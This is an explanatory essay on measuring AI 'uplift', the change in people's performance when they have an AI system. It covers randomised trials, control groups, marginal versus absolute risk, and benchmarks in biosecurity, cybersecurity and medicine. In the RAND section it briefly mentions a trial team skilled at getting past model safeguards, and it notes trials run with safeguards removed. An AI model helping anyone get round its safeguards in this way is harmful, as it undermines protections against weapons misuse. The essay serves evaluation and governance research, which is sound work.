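# Uplift as a measure of AI capability: why performance with AI is compared with performance without it

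## What uplift is and how it is measured

Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Evaluators measure it by comparing people who have the system with similar people who do not, usually in a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to groups at random. Much of the interest in uplift comes from worries about misuse. Governments and AI developers want to know how much a chatbot adds to what a would-be attacker could already do with a search engine. The same method works for office tasks or medicine. Uplift can also be zero or negative, since some people do worse with an AI system than without one.

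The UK AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* describes a simple example. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, recruited 500 people through an online platform to do tasks that imitate activities common to many jobs: monitoring a process, specifying equipment, planning work, and explaining information to others. It randomly chose each person's task and whether they could use a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) released in early 2025. Everyone had a short tutorial. AI graders marked the answers against a rubric for each task, and human graders checked a subset.

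People with the model scored 25% more points on average and earned 61% more points per minute. The difference in time alone was not statistically significant, so it could have been due to chance. Results varied a lot by task. For monitoring and for specifying equipment, quality rose by 22% and 23% with no detectable change in speed. For explaining information, quality did not improve but people took 42% less time. For planning, the institute found no significant effect on anything it measured. It treats all these figures as preliminary because the sample was small. The planning result needs the most caution because, with 500 people spread over four tasks, a modest gain could easily go undetected.

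### Two scores for every person

Statisticians define the quantity that such a trial is meant to estimate using the potential outcomes framework, in which each person has two potential scores on the same task. Y(1) is the score they would get with the AI system, and Y(0) is the score they would get without it in otherwise identical circumstances. The effect of the system on that person is Y(1) − Y(0).

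Nobody can observe this difference. Once someone has done the task with the AI, the score without it is out of reach, because a second attempt would come from a person who has already seen the task. Researchers therefore use comparison groups, as Gipiškis and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, explain, and what they estimate is an average over a population: the mean of Y(1) − Y(0), or average treatment effect. ("Treatment" is the medical word for whatever the experimenters give to one group and not the other.)

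As an example, the table shows how six invented people would score out of 100 with AI and without it. A real experimenter could not fill in both scores for each person.

| Person | Without AI, Y(0) | With AI, Y(1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| Ben | 30 | 50 | +20 |
| Chen | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Dina | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Emil | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Faye | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Average | 45 | 55 | +10 |

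The true average uplift is 10 points. Suppose Ana, Dina and Emil are randomly assigned the AI. They average 56.7, while Ben, Chen and Faye, working without it, average 46.7. The difference is 10, which happens to match the true uplift. A different draw could assign the AI to Ana, Ben and Chen, who would average 50, against 60 for the other three, and the trial would show a loss of 10 points. If those two groups were swapped, it would show a gain of 30.

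There are twenty ways to pick three people out of six. They form pairs like this one, in which the two groups trade places, and the two estimates in each pair average exactly 10 points. The method is therefore right on average, but a single draw can be off by as much as 20 points in this example, and two of the twenty draws would make a helpful AI look harmful. Larger groups reduce this problem because strong and weak performers then tend to spread evenly between them.

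If people chose for themselves whether to use the AI, the errors would no longer cancel. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen use it because they have the most to gain, and the others don't. The comparison then gives −10. Recruiting a thousand more people who choose in the same way would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

The average also doesn't show that Faye loses 10 points. Gipiškis and colleagues warn that an average effect can be near zero while some subgroups gain a great deal and others lose. The scores in the table also depend on everyone who receives the AI using it. If Dina never opens it, she scores 50 rather than 60, and the trial then estimates the effect of *offering* the AI (the "intent-to-treat" effect), which may be smaller than the effect on people who use it. The effect of offering the AI is the natural one to study when the question is what happens if a company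 releases a model to the public. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend reporting both effects.

How well do real trials fit this scheme? Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies or were running one. All but one of the 16 studies they discussed were randomised trials with an AI group and a control group. Samples ran from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The experts' complaints map quite closely onto the two columns of the table:

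- Y(1) has to mean the same thing for everyone who gets the AI, but developers change their models mid-study, sometimes silently. One expert, working on a cybersecurity study, saw what was nominally the same model begin to refuse many more requests.
- Y(0) has to mean working without the AI, but people in the control group can open a chatbot in another window. Patients in a drug trial usually have no such access to the drug.
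- People know whether they have the AI, so some of the measured effect may come from what they expect of it. Researchers can hide the groups from the graders but rarely from the participants.

A trial with any of these problems can still be useful. If people in the control group cheat by using AI, the trial will usually underestimate the benefit of a helpful AI, so the direction of the bias is known. A change to the model during the trial is harder to reason about, because the result combines the effects of different versions.

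### Assisted people, standalone models and older models

Uplift compares people who have an AI system with people who do not. Two other comparisons often appear alongside it, but neither can replace it.

One comparison is between people and a standalone model, meaning an AI that does the task with no human user. The people's score, called a human baseline, is the usual basis for claims that a model is "superhuman". Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and found the methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between human and model performance reliably. Even a perfect human baseline would not measure how well people do the task when they use the model.

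The other comparison is between a new model and an older one. Developers make it at nearly every release. It shows whether the technology has advanced, but not whether either model helps anyone.

The six invented people average 45 without the AI and 55 with it, so uplift is 10 points. Suppose the model alone scores 70 and its predecessor scored 60. The model then scores 25 points higher than the unassisted people and 10 points higher than its predecessor. The assisted people score 15 points lower than the model alone, so they would have done better to submit its answers unchanged. That could happen if they distrusted good advice or asked poor questions. If the model alone had scored 50 and uplift were still 10, people using the model would have outscored both the model alone and the unassisted people.

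Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call that last result synergy and distinguish it from uplift, which requires only that assisted people beat unassisted ones. They want every study to include three conditions: people with their ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone condition costs little compared with recruiting participants, and it can show whether the assisted group merely relayed the model's output.

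An early British project drew a conclusion about uplift from data that compared models with experts. The AI Safety Institute (2024), now the AI Security Institute, worked with the security company Trail of Bits to find out whether language models make cyber-attacks easier for novices. Experts split an attack into separate tasks and scored the models' performance on each against that of experts. The institute concluded that there may be a limited number of tasks on which a model could increase a novice's capability. This may well have been right, but it was inferred from the models' scores. The institute itself pointed out that the findings rested on expert judgement and that it had not measured how people performed without a model.

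### Control condition and reference baseline

The control group works without AI but still has other resources, so a study must specify what those are. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, defines uplift relative to a "status quo", such as the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices either a language model or internet-only resources across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial by the AI developer Anthropic in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. According to Paskov and colleagues, other studies give the control group human experts or alternative software.

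Paskov and colleagues distinguish between a control condition and a baseline, which much of the literature blurs together. A control condition is what the comparison group in a single study may use, and it allows the researchers to say that the AI caused the difference. They use "baseline" to mean a reference point for judging the size of an uplift across studies or over time. One of their experts gave the example of Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, so a trial that removes only Copilot measures something different from a trial that removes both.

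OpenAI's safety policy contains a reference baseline of this kind. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's threshold for biological and chemical risk as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, relative to the tools available in 2021. A trial with a sound control condition can still fail to address that threshold if its control group searched a web that has changed a good deal since 2021. The trial's estimate would be correct for its own comparison, but applying it to the policy would require further argument. Which baseline a policy should use is contested.

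Gipiškis and colleagues note that "baseline" may also mean participants' own scores before the study began, and warn that such scores cannot replace a randomised control group. Someone who scores higher on a test with AI in June than on a test without it in March may have improved because of something they learned in between, rather than because of the AI.

### The dispute over the word

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to Gipiškis and colleagues, who compare four of them, the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK institute associates the word with bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. Anthropic has a similar focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and when it does, it means changes in a model's performance from one version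 to the next.

That account describes the cited documents accurately, but it makes the organisations look more consistent than they are. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), the source for RAND's broad usage, treats human uplift studies as a general type of evaluation alongside benchmarks, which are fixed tests of a model. A year later, RAND applied the word to misuse in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 157 people, half of them with AI, and reported an uplift of 18 percentage points for novices completing the easiest attack and 5 for technical participants, but most of its estimates for completing whole attacks were not statistically significant. The UK institute has moved the other way, using "uplift" in its workplace trial to describe gains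 in the quality of office tasks. OpenAI has also used the word for human performance, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which found "at most a mild uplift" in the accuracy of biology experts and students who had GPT-4.

Anthropic uses the term "uplift" most loosely. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document released with the model, applies the term both to trials and to a rating from 0 to 4 that experts assign after working with the model. A 0 means no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search, and a 4 means rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biology experts gave a median of 2. One chemistry expert gave 0, while two others found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert. Each expert observes something like Y(1), the result with the model, but only imagines Y(0), the result without it.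 Participants in a separate exercise on defending crops also had to imagine Y(0), and seven of the nine judged the task impossible without the model. They may have been right, but no matching group tried it without the model. Ratings like these are quick to collect and can draw on deep expertise, but they don't estimate a treatment effect.

Another reason Gipiškis and colleagues avoid "uplift" as a main term is that it presumes improvement. They think this biases how researchers design, analyse and report their studies, and they prefer "treatment effect", which fits a gain, a loss or no change. Paskov and colleagues agree that "human uplift study" is a misnomer, since some of these studies find no increase, but keep it because the field has settled on it. The concern about bias has some merit. The AI Safety Institute observed in 2024 that language models are often wrong and may even degrade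 a novice's capability, and a researcher who looks only for gains could miss that. However, the usual definition is already neutral. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk, the aim of an uplift study is to measure how much an AI system "affects" human performance. If a trial subtracts the average score without AI from the average score with it, a loss will appear as a negative number, whatever researchers call the effect.

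*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) makes a more basic complaint, that uplift "is not well defined" and so is hard to measure. What counts as success depends on who the imagined user is and what that person wants. The study therefore measures success at several points along a task and records how people use the AI, instead of running one test of whether uplift occurred. Gipiškis and colleagues would address the vagueness by having researchers specify the AI system, the outcome, the population and the counterfactual being compared. For the British workplace trial, that gives something like "a randomised trial estimating the effect of a language model from early 2025 on the task scores of 500 people recruited online, compared with having no AI tools". This description is long, but it rules out most misreadings of "25% uplift".

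## The case for measuring a difference

Suppose people try two tasks, X and Y. On X, 80% succeed without an AI system and 85% succeed with it. On Y, 5% succeed without it and 40% succeed with it. X ranks higher on absolute performance, which is the success rate with AI (85% against 40%), but Y ranks higher on uplift, which is the gain from using AI (35 percentage points against 5).

Each ranking is right for a different question. A planner preparing for what people can do with AI should look at absolute performance, because 85 of every hundred people who try will complete X and only 40 will complete Y. Someone deciding whether to withhold the AI should look at uplift. Without the AI, 80 people in a hundred could still complete X and five could still complete Y, so withholding it would stop five people from completing X and 35 from completing Y.

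Supporters of measuring uplift make four claims, which people often treat as one: that only a comparison shows what the AI caused, that restricting a model can prevent only what the model adds, that a trial on people captures how they use the model, and that a change is easier to estimate than a total. The claims rest on different assumptions, and some are stronger than others.

### What the AI caused

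A success rate of 85% with AI does not show how much the AI helped. The AI added 85 percentage points if nobody could do the task alone, but took away 15 if everybody could. Gipiškis and colleagues argue in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* that decisions about releasing a model or setting a safety threshold need evidence of what the AI caused. When an organisation's performance improves after it adopts AI, for example, the cause may be a reorganisation in the same months.

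An early warning about chatbots and biological weapons rested on an exercise with no comparison group. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students and instructors without scientific training formed three groups of three or four. They spent an hour asking chatbots, including GPT-4, how a non-expert might cause a pandemic. The paper concluded from their reports that AI can make catastrophic biological risks worse. But no group worked without chatbots, so the exercise could not show how far equally bright students would have got in an hour with a search engine. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so some of what they found may not have come from the chatbots. Soice and colleagues called the exercise qualitative rather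 than rigorous, and published it because they found the results worrying enough. That is a fair reason to publish, but the exercise could not support their causal conclusion.

Sceptics replied that chatbots gave bad actors nothing they couldn't already find with a search engine. Much of the early doubt about the danger rested on this argument, according to *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) noted that chatbots can combine many sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and raise points the user didn't know to ask about. But it was still unknown whether the chatbots of the time taught people about biological misuse better than a search engine did.

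That dispute largely explains why internet search, the tool a would-be attacker already had, became the usual comparison. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) defends the choice on those grounds, calling the internet "the most easily accessible alternative". The design is also convenient, since both groups can keep the internet and only one gets the AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) still measured a new model against internet access, using 527 usable "red teams" (participants who play the attacker) after inviting over 7,000 people. However, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out, search engines now include AI, so a control group with "only the internet" may be getting some AI help.

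*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an early controlled test by RAND. Twelve teams of three researchers had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a hypothetical attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two large language models available in summer 2023. RAND assigned the teams at random. Four biology experts and four security experts then rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and for operational feasibility, and RAND combined the two ratings into one score.

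The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, a gap of at least 0.22 points in either direction would still occur about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that those models were not capable enough to help plan such an attack.

The scores alone don't support quite so firm a conclusion. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from a loss of roughly 1.2 points to a gain of roughly 0.8, so a modest benefit remained possible. Each scenario also had only one internet-only team, so one unusual team could shift the result. In the fourth scenario, that team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise, and excluding that scenario widens the gap against the models to nearly 0.6 points. The trial did show that these models gave no large advantage on this task. But in Anthropic's later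 planning trials, which used newer models, scores were much higher with AI.

Three further teams, outside the main comparison, illustrate the causal argument better than the averages do. The members of one were skilled at getting past a model's safeguards. This team had a language model and produced the highest-scoring plan of all fifteen, at 5.24, although only four experts rated it and it skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by the chat logs and conversations with the team, the score seems to have come mostly from careful reading of the academic literature. Anyone looking only at assisted scores would have taken this plan as the clearest sign of danger from AI.

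A comparison can also find no uplift, as happened in 2024 when Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot on basic biology procedures with eight people. Some had Claude and some had only the internet, and everyone did surprisingly well. If Anthropic had watched only the people with Claude, it might have credited Claude with their success. But eight people are too few to rule out an effect, and when nearly everyone succeeds, there is little room for Claude to improve the results.

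The causal argument assumes that the control group works without the AI, that the two groups are otherwise alike, and that the study is large enough to detect an effect worth worrying about. Gipiškis and colleagues would accept a new causal claim only at p below 0.005, rather than the usual 0.05. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but at any given sample size it also makes a study more likely to miss a real uplift, which may be the worse mistake when the capability is dangerous.

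### What a restriction can prevent

Withholding a model cannot stop people from doing what they would have done without it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) applied this idea to the publication of AI research, calling it "counterfactual possession". The effect of publishing depends on whether attackers and defenders would have acquired the same knowledge anyway. For example, if a government wants to spread disinformation with machine-written text and employs researchers who could build the tools themselves, keeping a paper secret would do little to stop it.

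The same reasoning entered AI policy through the dispute over open models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer cannot take back weights once they are out. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a policy brief urged people to consider the marginal risk of open models, relative either to closed models or to technologies that already existed. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that advice into a procedure at a time when the US Commerce Department was preparing a report on open models for the President. An analyst should:

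1. specify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
2. establish how much risk exists without open models;
3. establish what defences exist;
4. present evidence of the risk that open models add;
5. consider how easily society could defend against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues judged six of seven earlier studies of misuse incomplete by this standard. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it cannot show by itself that open models increase the risk to society. Their findings did not always favour release. They judged the marginal risk low in early 2024 for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use them as well. But they judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Although image editors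 had made such pictures possible for years, open models let people with no expertise produce them of a specific person.

The procedure does not determine whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues note that it provides no way to weigh added risk against added benefit and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports the central idea that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities, but says most evaluations still do not make the comparison systematically. It also warns against treating the comparison at release as final, because other people can later retrain an open model and weaken its safeguards.

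This argument applies to restricting models, but not to every precaution. Soice and colleagues also recommended that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening can stop an attacker who never used a chatbot, so its value depends on the total risk, not only the part AI adds.

There is also some disagreement about whether a trial needs to inform a yes-or-no decision. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* defends its descriptive approach by arguing that regulators do not currently face a yes-or-no choice that depends on a single answer. That may be true, but developers face such a choice with every release.

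The argument is weakest when several developers release similar models. Suppose three companies each offer a model that would raise success on a task from 5% to 40%. If one company withdraws its model and all its users switch to another, success stays at 40%. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its model adds nothing, although the three together add 35 percentage points. If each model is instead compared with what was available before its release, the first adds all 35 points and the other two add none, even if the models are identical.

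A company and a government therefore need different comparisons. The company controls one model, so it should compare the present with a world that lacks that model but still has its competitors' models. A government that can restrict all three models should compare the present with a world that has none of them, and it could prevent 35 successes in every hundred attempts.

When a single company withdraws its model, the effect is zero only if every user switches to an equally capable rival. Suppose 100 people using the model would have 40 successes. After the withdrawal, 80 of them move to a rival and have 32 successes, while the other 20 go back to a search engine and have one. The total is 33 instead of 40, so the withdrawal has prevented seven successes. Real users might not switch because the rival costs more or refuses more requests, and a company that assumes everyone will switch will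 underestimate how much its withdrawal prevents.

An earlier version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The current version (2026) separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, though it says this has not happened yet.

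Anthropic has placed some limits on its use of the argument. It promises to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution is small. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the company's regular risk reports will assess both overall and marginal risk. If a marginal argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the report must be approved by the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If Anthropic clearly leads its competitors with a highly capable model, it says it will delay as needed until it has a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment fits the argument's logic, since a company with a clear lead cannot claim that others already provide what its model adds.

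These rules make the argument harder to abuse, but they don't solve the coordination problem. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would narrow the comparison instead. It accepts internet search as a reference point but rejects comparing a new model with all other available models. Some widely available models already lack adequate safeguards, and each release could then be used to justify the next.

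### What people do with the help

Users may fail to benefit from much of the information a model can provide because they ask poor questions, disbelieve a correct answer, or lack the skill to act on it. Anthropic gives this as a reason to go beyond what it calls a quiz and test real people in conditions close to the situation of concern.

The RAND trial shows that several things can keep a model's knowledge from improving a plan. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its teams mostly used the internet instead. The other gave more information, but its teams lost time checking it. Teams' impressions of a model's help were also a poor guide to plan quality. One team reported getting the information it needed from its model, but its plan received the lowest score of the twelve.

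This is a good argument for testing people, but by itself it doesn't require a control group, because the assisted group's score already reflects poor questions and misplaced trust. A control group is needed to account for what people give up by using the AI. People checking a chatbot's answers could have spent that time reading, and only a comparison with people who did can show whether using the chatbot helped more.

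The argument also assumes that participants resemble the people of concern in skill, patience and motivation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may change performance dramatically, and a paid volunteer may give up sooner than a committed attacker. Results also depend on whether the model's safeguards are in place. RAND's teams had to contend with refusals, so RAND measured the help people could get from models with safeguards. Anthropic removed its model's safeguards for its planning trials, which therefore measured the help available if those safeguards failed. Both measurements are useful, but a difference between their results could come as easily from the safeguards as from progress in the models.

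### When the total cannot be known

Nobody has enough data to calculate the probability of a catastrophic biological attack. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, of which 36 used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. A trial can at least estimate how AI changes performance on some of the steps in such an attack.

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines marginal risk as the risk of a new system minus the risk of the one it replaces. It recommends estimating this difference directly when the correct answer is unknowable, delayed, expensive to obtain or withheld. In its example, an organisation has two people score each application for funding or a contract, and is considering replacing one of them with a language model. The organisation has no record of which past scores were right, but it can still compare how the two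 arrangements behave.

Comparing behaviour is not quite the same as comparing risk, though. Chen and colleagues propose consistency as one measure, assuming that a more predictable system is less risky, but a system that makes the same mistake every time would also score well.

Let N be the number of attempts at some harmful act in a year, p the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H the harm from each success. The expected harm is N × p × H. If AI raises the probability from p₀ to p₁ and changes nothing else, the added harm is N × H × (p₁ − p₀), so calculating it requires N and H as well as the difference in probability. Dividing the new expected harm by the old gives p₁/p₀, which can be calculated without N or H because they cancel. On task Y, where success rises from 5% to 40%, expected harm becomes eight times what it was.

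To judge whether an eightfold increase matters, however, one does need N and H, because eight times a negligible harm may still be negligible. N and H may also change. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask experts to consider whether AI will lead less skilled people to try, speed up their attempts or increase the damage. If the number of attempts on Y also doubled, expected harm would rise sixteenfold, but a trial that tells its participants to attempt the task would not measure the doubling.

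Murray and colleagues estimate the total risk by first estimating the risk without AI, from past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimating what AI adds. As a check, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. But this check used only one reviewer, in a field with many recorded incidents. For biological weapons, they note, the lack of recent attacks gives only an upper limit on the risk without AI. Although a change may be easier to measure than a total, uplift studies cost more than benchmarks, apply to one model and soon go out of date, so they prefer to base their estimates of AI's contribution on benchmarks.

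The measurability argument also holds only if the starting level of risk is tolerable. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the organisation already accepts the risk of its two human reviewers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule in European transport regulation, under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. The rule works well for railways because the regulator can check the existing level of risk against years of accident records. There is no comparable record for catastrophic misuse of AI, and if the starting level was already too dangerous, finding that a new model adds nothing to it does not make the risk acceptable.

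## The case for measuring absolute performance

A trial can show zero uplift from an AI system that gets nearly everything right when it does the task by itself. This would happen if people with the system kept overruling its correct answers and so did no better than people without it. A regulator who saw only the trial would not know how capable the system was.

Cases like this are the main reason some evaluators prefer absolute performance, whether of an assisted person or of a model working alone. Another reason is speed, since a developer can rerun a benchmark on each new model within days, while a trial on people takes months. And for some decisions, how well users perform without AI may not matter much. A system with dangerous enough abilities needs safeguards whether its users are beginners or experts.

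### When users hold the system back

In the earlier example of six invented people, uplift was 10 points, but it would have been 25 if they had all submitted the model's answers unchanged. Teaching people when to trust the model, for instance, could achieve most of that larger gain without improving the model.

Real users lose a good deal this way. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. It compared results across different tests using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of people alone and AI alone. On a test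 with a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be about 13 points above people alone and about 5 points below the better of the two.

The 0.64 is a sizeable uplift, but the shortfall shows that people with an uplift of that size can still get worse results than they would have by delegating the task to the AI or working without it.

The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task alone. Where people had outscored the AI, the combination did better than people alone, with an effect size of 0.46. Where the AI had outscored people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI's advice. If so, trials may increasingly understate models' abilities as models overtake people, because users will more often override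 correct answers.

That is an extrapolation, and the evidence for it has some weaknesses. The experiments with strong AI also differed in other ways from those with weak AI. Roughly nine in ten results came from decision tasks, such as classifying an image with a recommendation from the AI, and most of the research predates the wide use of chatbots. On tasks that involved creating something, people and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.19, but there were so few results that the true effect could be zero. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because when people and AI are closely matched, whichever scores higher in an experiment does so partly by luck, and the combination has to beat that lucky score. Still, newer evidence from chatbots supports the extrapolation, since the models in Zhang and colleagues' biosecurity trial outscored the novices who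 were using them.

The case for measuring absolute performance is stronger when the model could take over the task. An AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions such as running programs, can write and test software without help. In laboratory work, somebody still has to handle the equipment, so that person's limitations are part of the risk being assessed rather than a flaw in the trial.

Evaluators can also address the problem within a trial by letting participants hand the whole task to an agent. The six invented people would then show the full 25 points of uplift. So the objection applies more to trials that hold users back than to subtracting the score without AI from the score with it. For people who delegate everything, the model's score on its own is a reasonable estimate of their score with AI, but their score without AI still has to come from a control group.

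### Models against virologists and physicians

The best-known absolute measure in biosecurity is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes it as 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. The questions, many of which include images, are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet. About three dozen expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the portions of the test that matched their specialities.

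In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, higher than 94% of the virologists on questions from their own fields. Scores have since risen. In May 2026, Anthropic reported 47% for Claude Opus 4.8, 50% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview. Hindustan Times reports scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models at about that time, and says they perform about as well as teams of top virologists. Models that score more than twice as high as the average expert therefore look much less superhuman when compared with a few experts working together.

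The marking also affects how large the gap looks. Each question lists several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they pick every correct one and no others. Suppose a question has five statements and errors on them are independent. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets the whole question right 22% of the time (0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22), the same as the average virologist. Someone who judges each statement correctly 90% of the time gets 59% (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), close to the best models. The models are ahead, but a gap between 22% and 59% on whole questions could come from a gap between 74% and 90% on individual statements.

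*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a similar comparison in medicine, from a study in *Science* of Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%, so the gap shrank from 47 points to 33.

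The physicians in that study could use reference materials. Those in an earlier preprint on MAI-DxO, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), could not, and they averaged only 20% on the journal's cases. Reference materials may not explain the whole difference, since the studies may differ in other ways. But doctors do look things up in practice, so a human baseline that prevents this will make the AI look better by comparison than it should.

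Neither the virology test nor the *Science* comparison measures uplift, because nobody in either one is using the AI. The 47-point gap on hard cases is what a hospital would gain if it replaced a generalist with MAI-DxO and everything else stayed the same. A physician using MAI-DxO might gain the same 47 points by always adopting its diagnosis, nothing by ignoring it, or more than 47 by catching some of its errors. The virology test is even further from measuring uplift, because its human baseline is the experts' 22%, while biosecurity researchers worry most about novices. A novice would probably score lower without AI and may not be able to use an expert-level answer.

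The main reply to the case for benchmarks is that the scores may not carry over to real work. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the tests that eight AI companies used, or failed to use, as of June 2025. Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

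Ho and Berg think a model that does badly on questions about biology probably adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous, because knowing the answers is only one of the things an attacker needs. Others include physical skill, which people mostly learn by doing, and access to a well-equipped laboratory. In a trial by the non-profit Active Site, for example, AI models gave novices no significant uplift in a real laboratory.

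A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the best performance out of the model, because a poorly written prompt can make a capable model score low.

Benchmarks also differ in how closely they resemble the actual work. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the two most common alternatives. One of these, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, often reads like a science quiz. In part of the other, LAB-Bench, models look for errors that the testers inserted into published procedures. Ho and Berg point out that a real attacker could look up the correct version.

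They nevertheless thought Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Although Anthropic had not shown that the model would enable an amateur to build a weapon, it had found that it could no longer rule this out. High benchmark scores are good evidence for that more modest claim, which is a reasonable basis for a precaution, at least until somebody runs a better test.

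### Fast tests and slow trials

Even a well-run uplift trial can be out of date by the time its results are published. According to Hindustan Times, four new frontier models with better biological capabilities appeared in the six months that Active Site took to publish its results. Anyone who wants to know what those models can do has to choose between a rigorous result about an older model and a cruder result about a current one.

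Another practical advantage of benchmarks is that different models can be given the same test. Ho and Berg call benchmarks the only type of evaluation that people can easily compare in numbers across companies and over time. Two uplift trials usually have different participants, time limits and control groups, so a gain of 20 points in one and 10 in the other may be little evidence of which model helps more.

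Anthropic relied on this when it released Claude Opus 4.8, which came only six weeks after its predecessor, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8*. Anthropic ran automated tests for biological risk, but no uplift trials or sessions with expert testers. It reasoned that the model did not go beyond Claude Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to fall short of its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz accepted that Opus 4.8 did not add much to these risks, but he disliked that Anthropic skipped tests, because he thought a company should keep up the habit of running them.

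*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the shortcut works only if Opus 4.8 is not more capable than Mythos Preview in any relevant respect. Opus 4.8 scored higher on parts of two of the biological evaluations, though Anthropic discounted those results.

The shortcut also assumes that the help people get from a model rises and falls with its benchmark score. That seems a fair guess for two models from the same company a few weeks apart. But people may get more help from the lower-scoring model if it explains itself better or makes fewer confident mistakes. A developer could check the assumption by running both a trial and a benchmark on a few models. If the results rise together, the developer could rely on the benchmark between trials. Without such a check, the benchmark only ranks the models, and the size of the uplift remains unknown.

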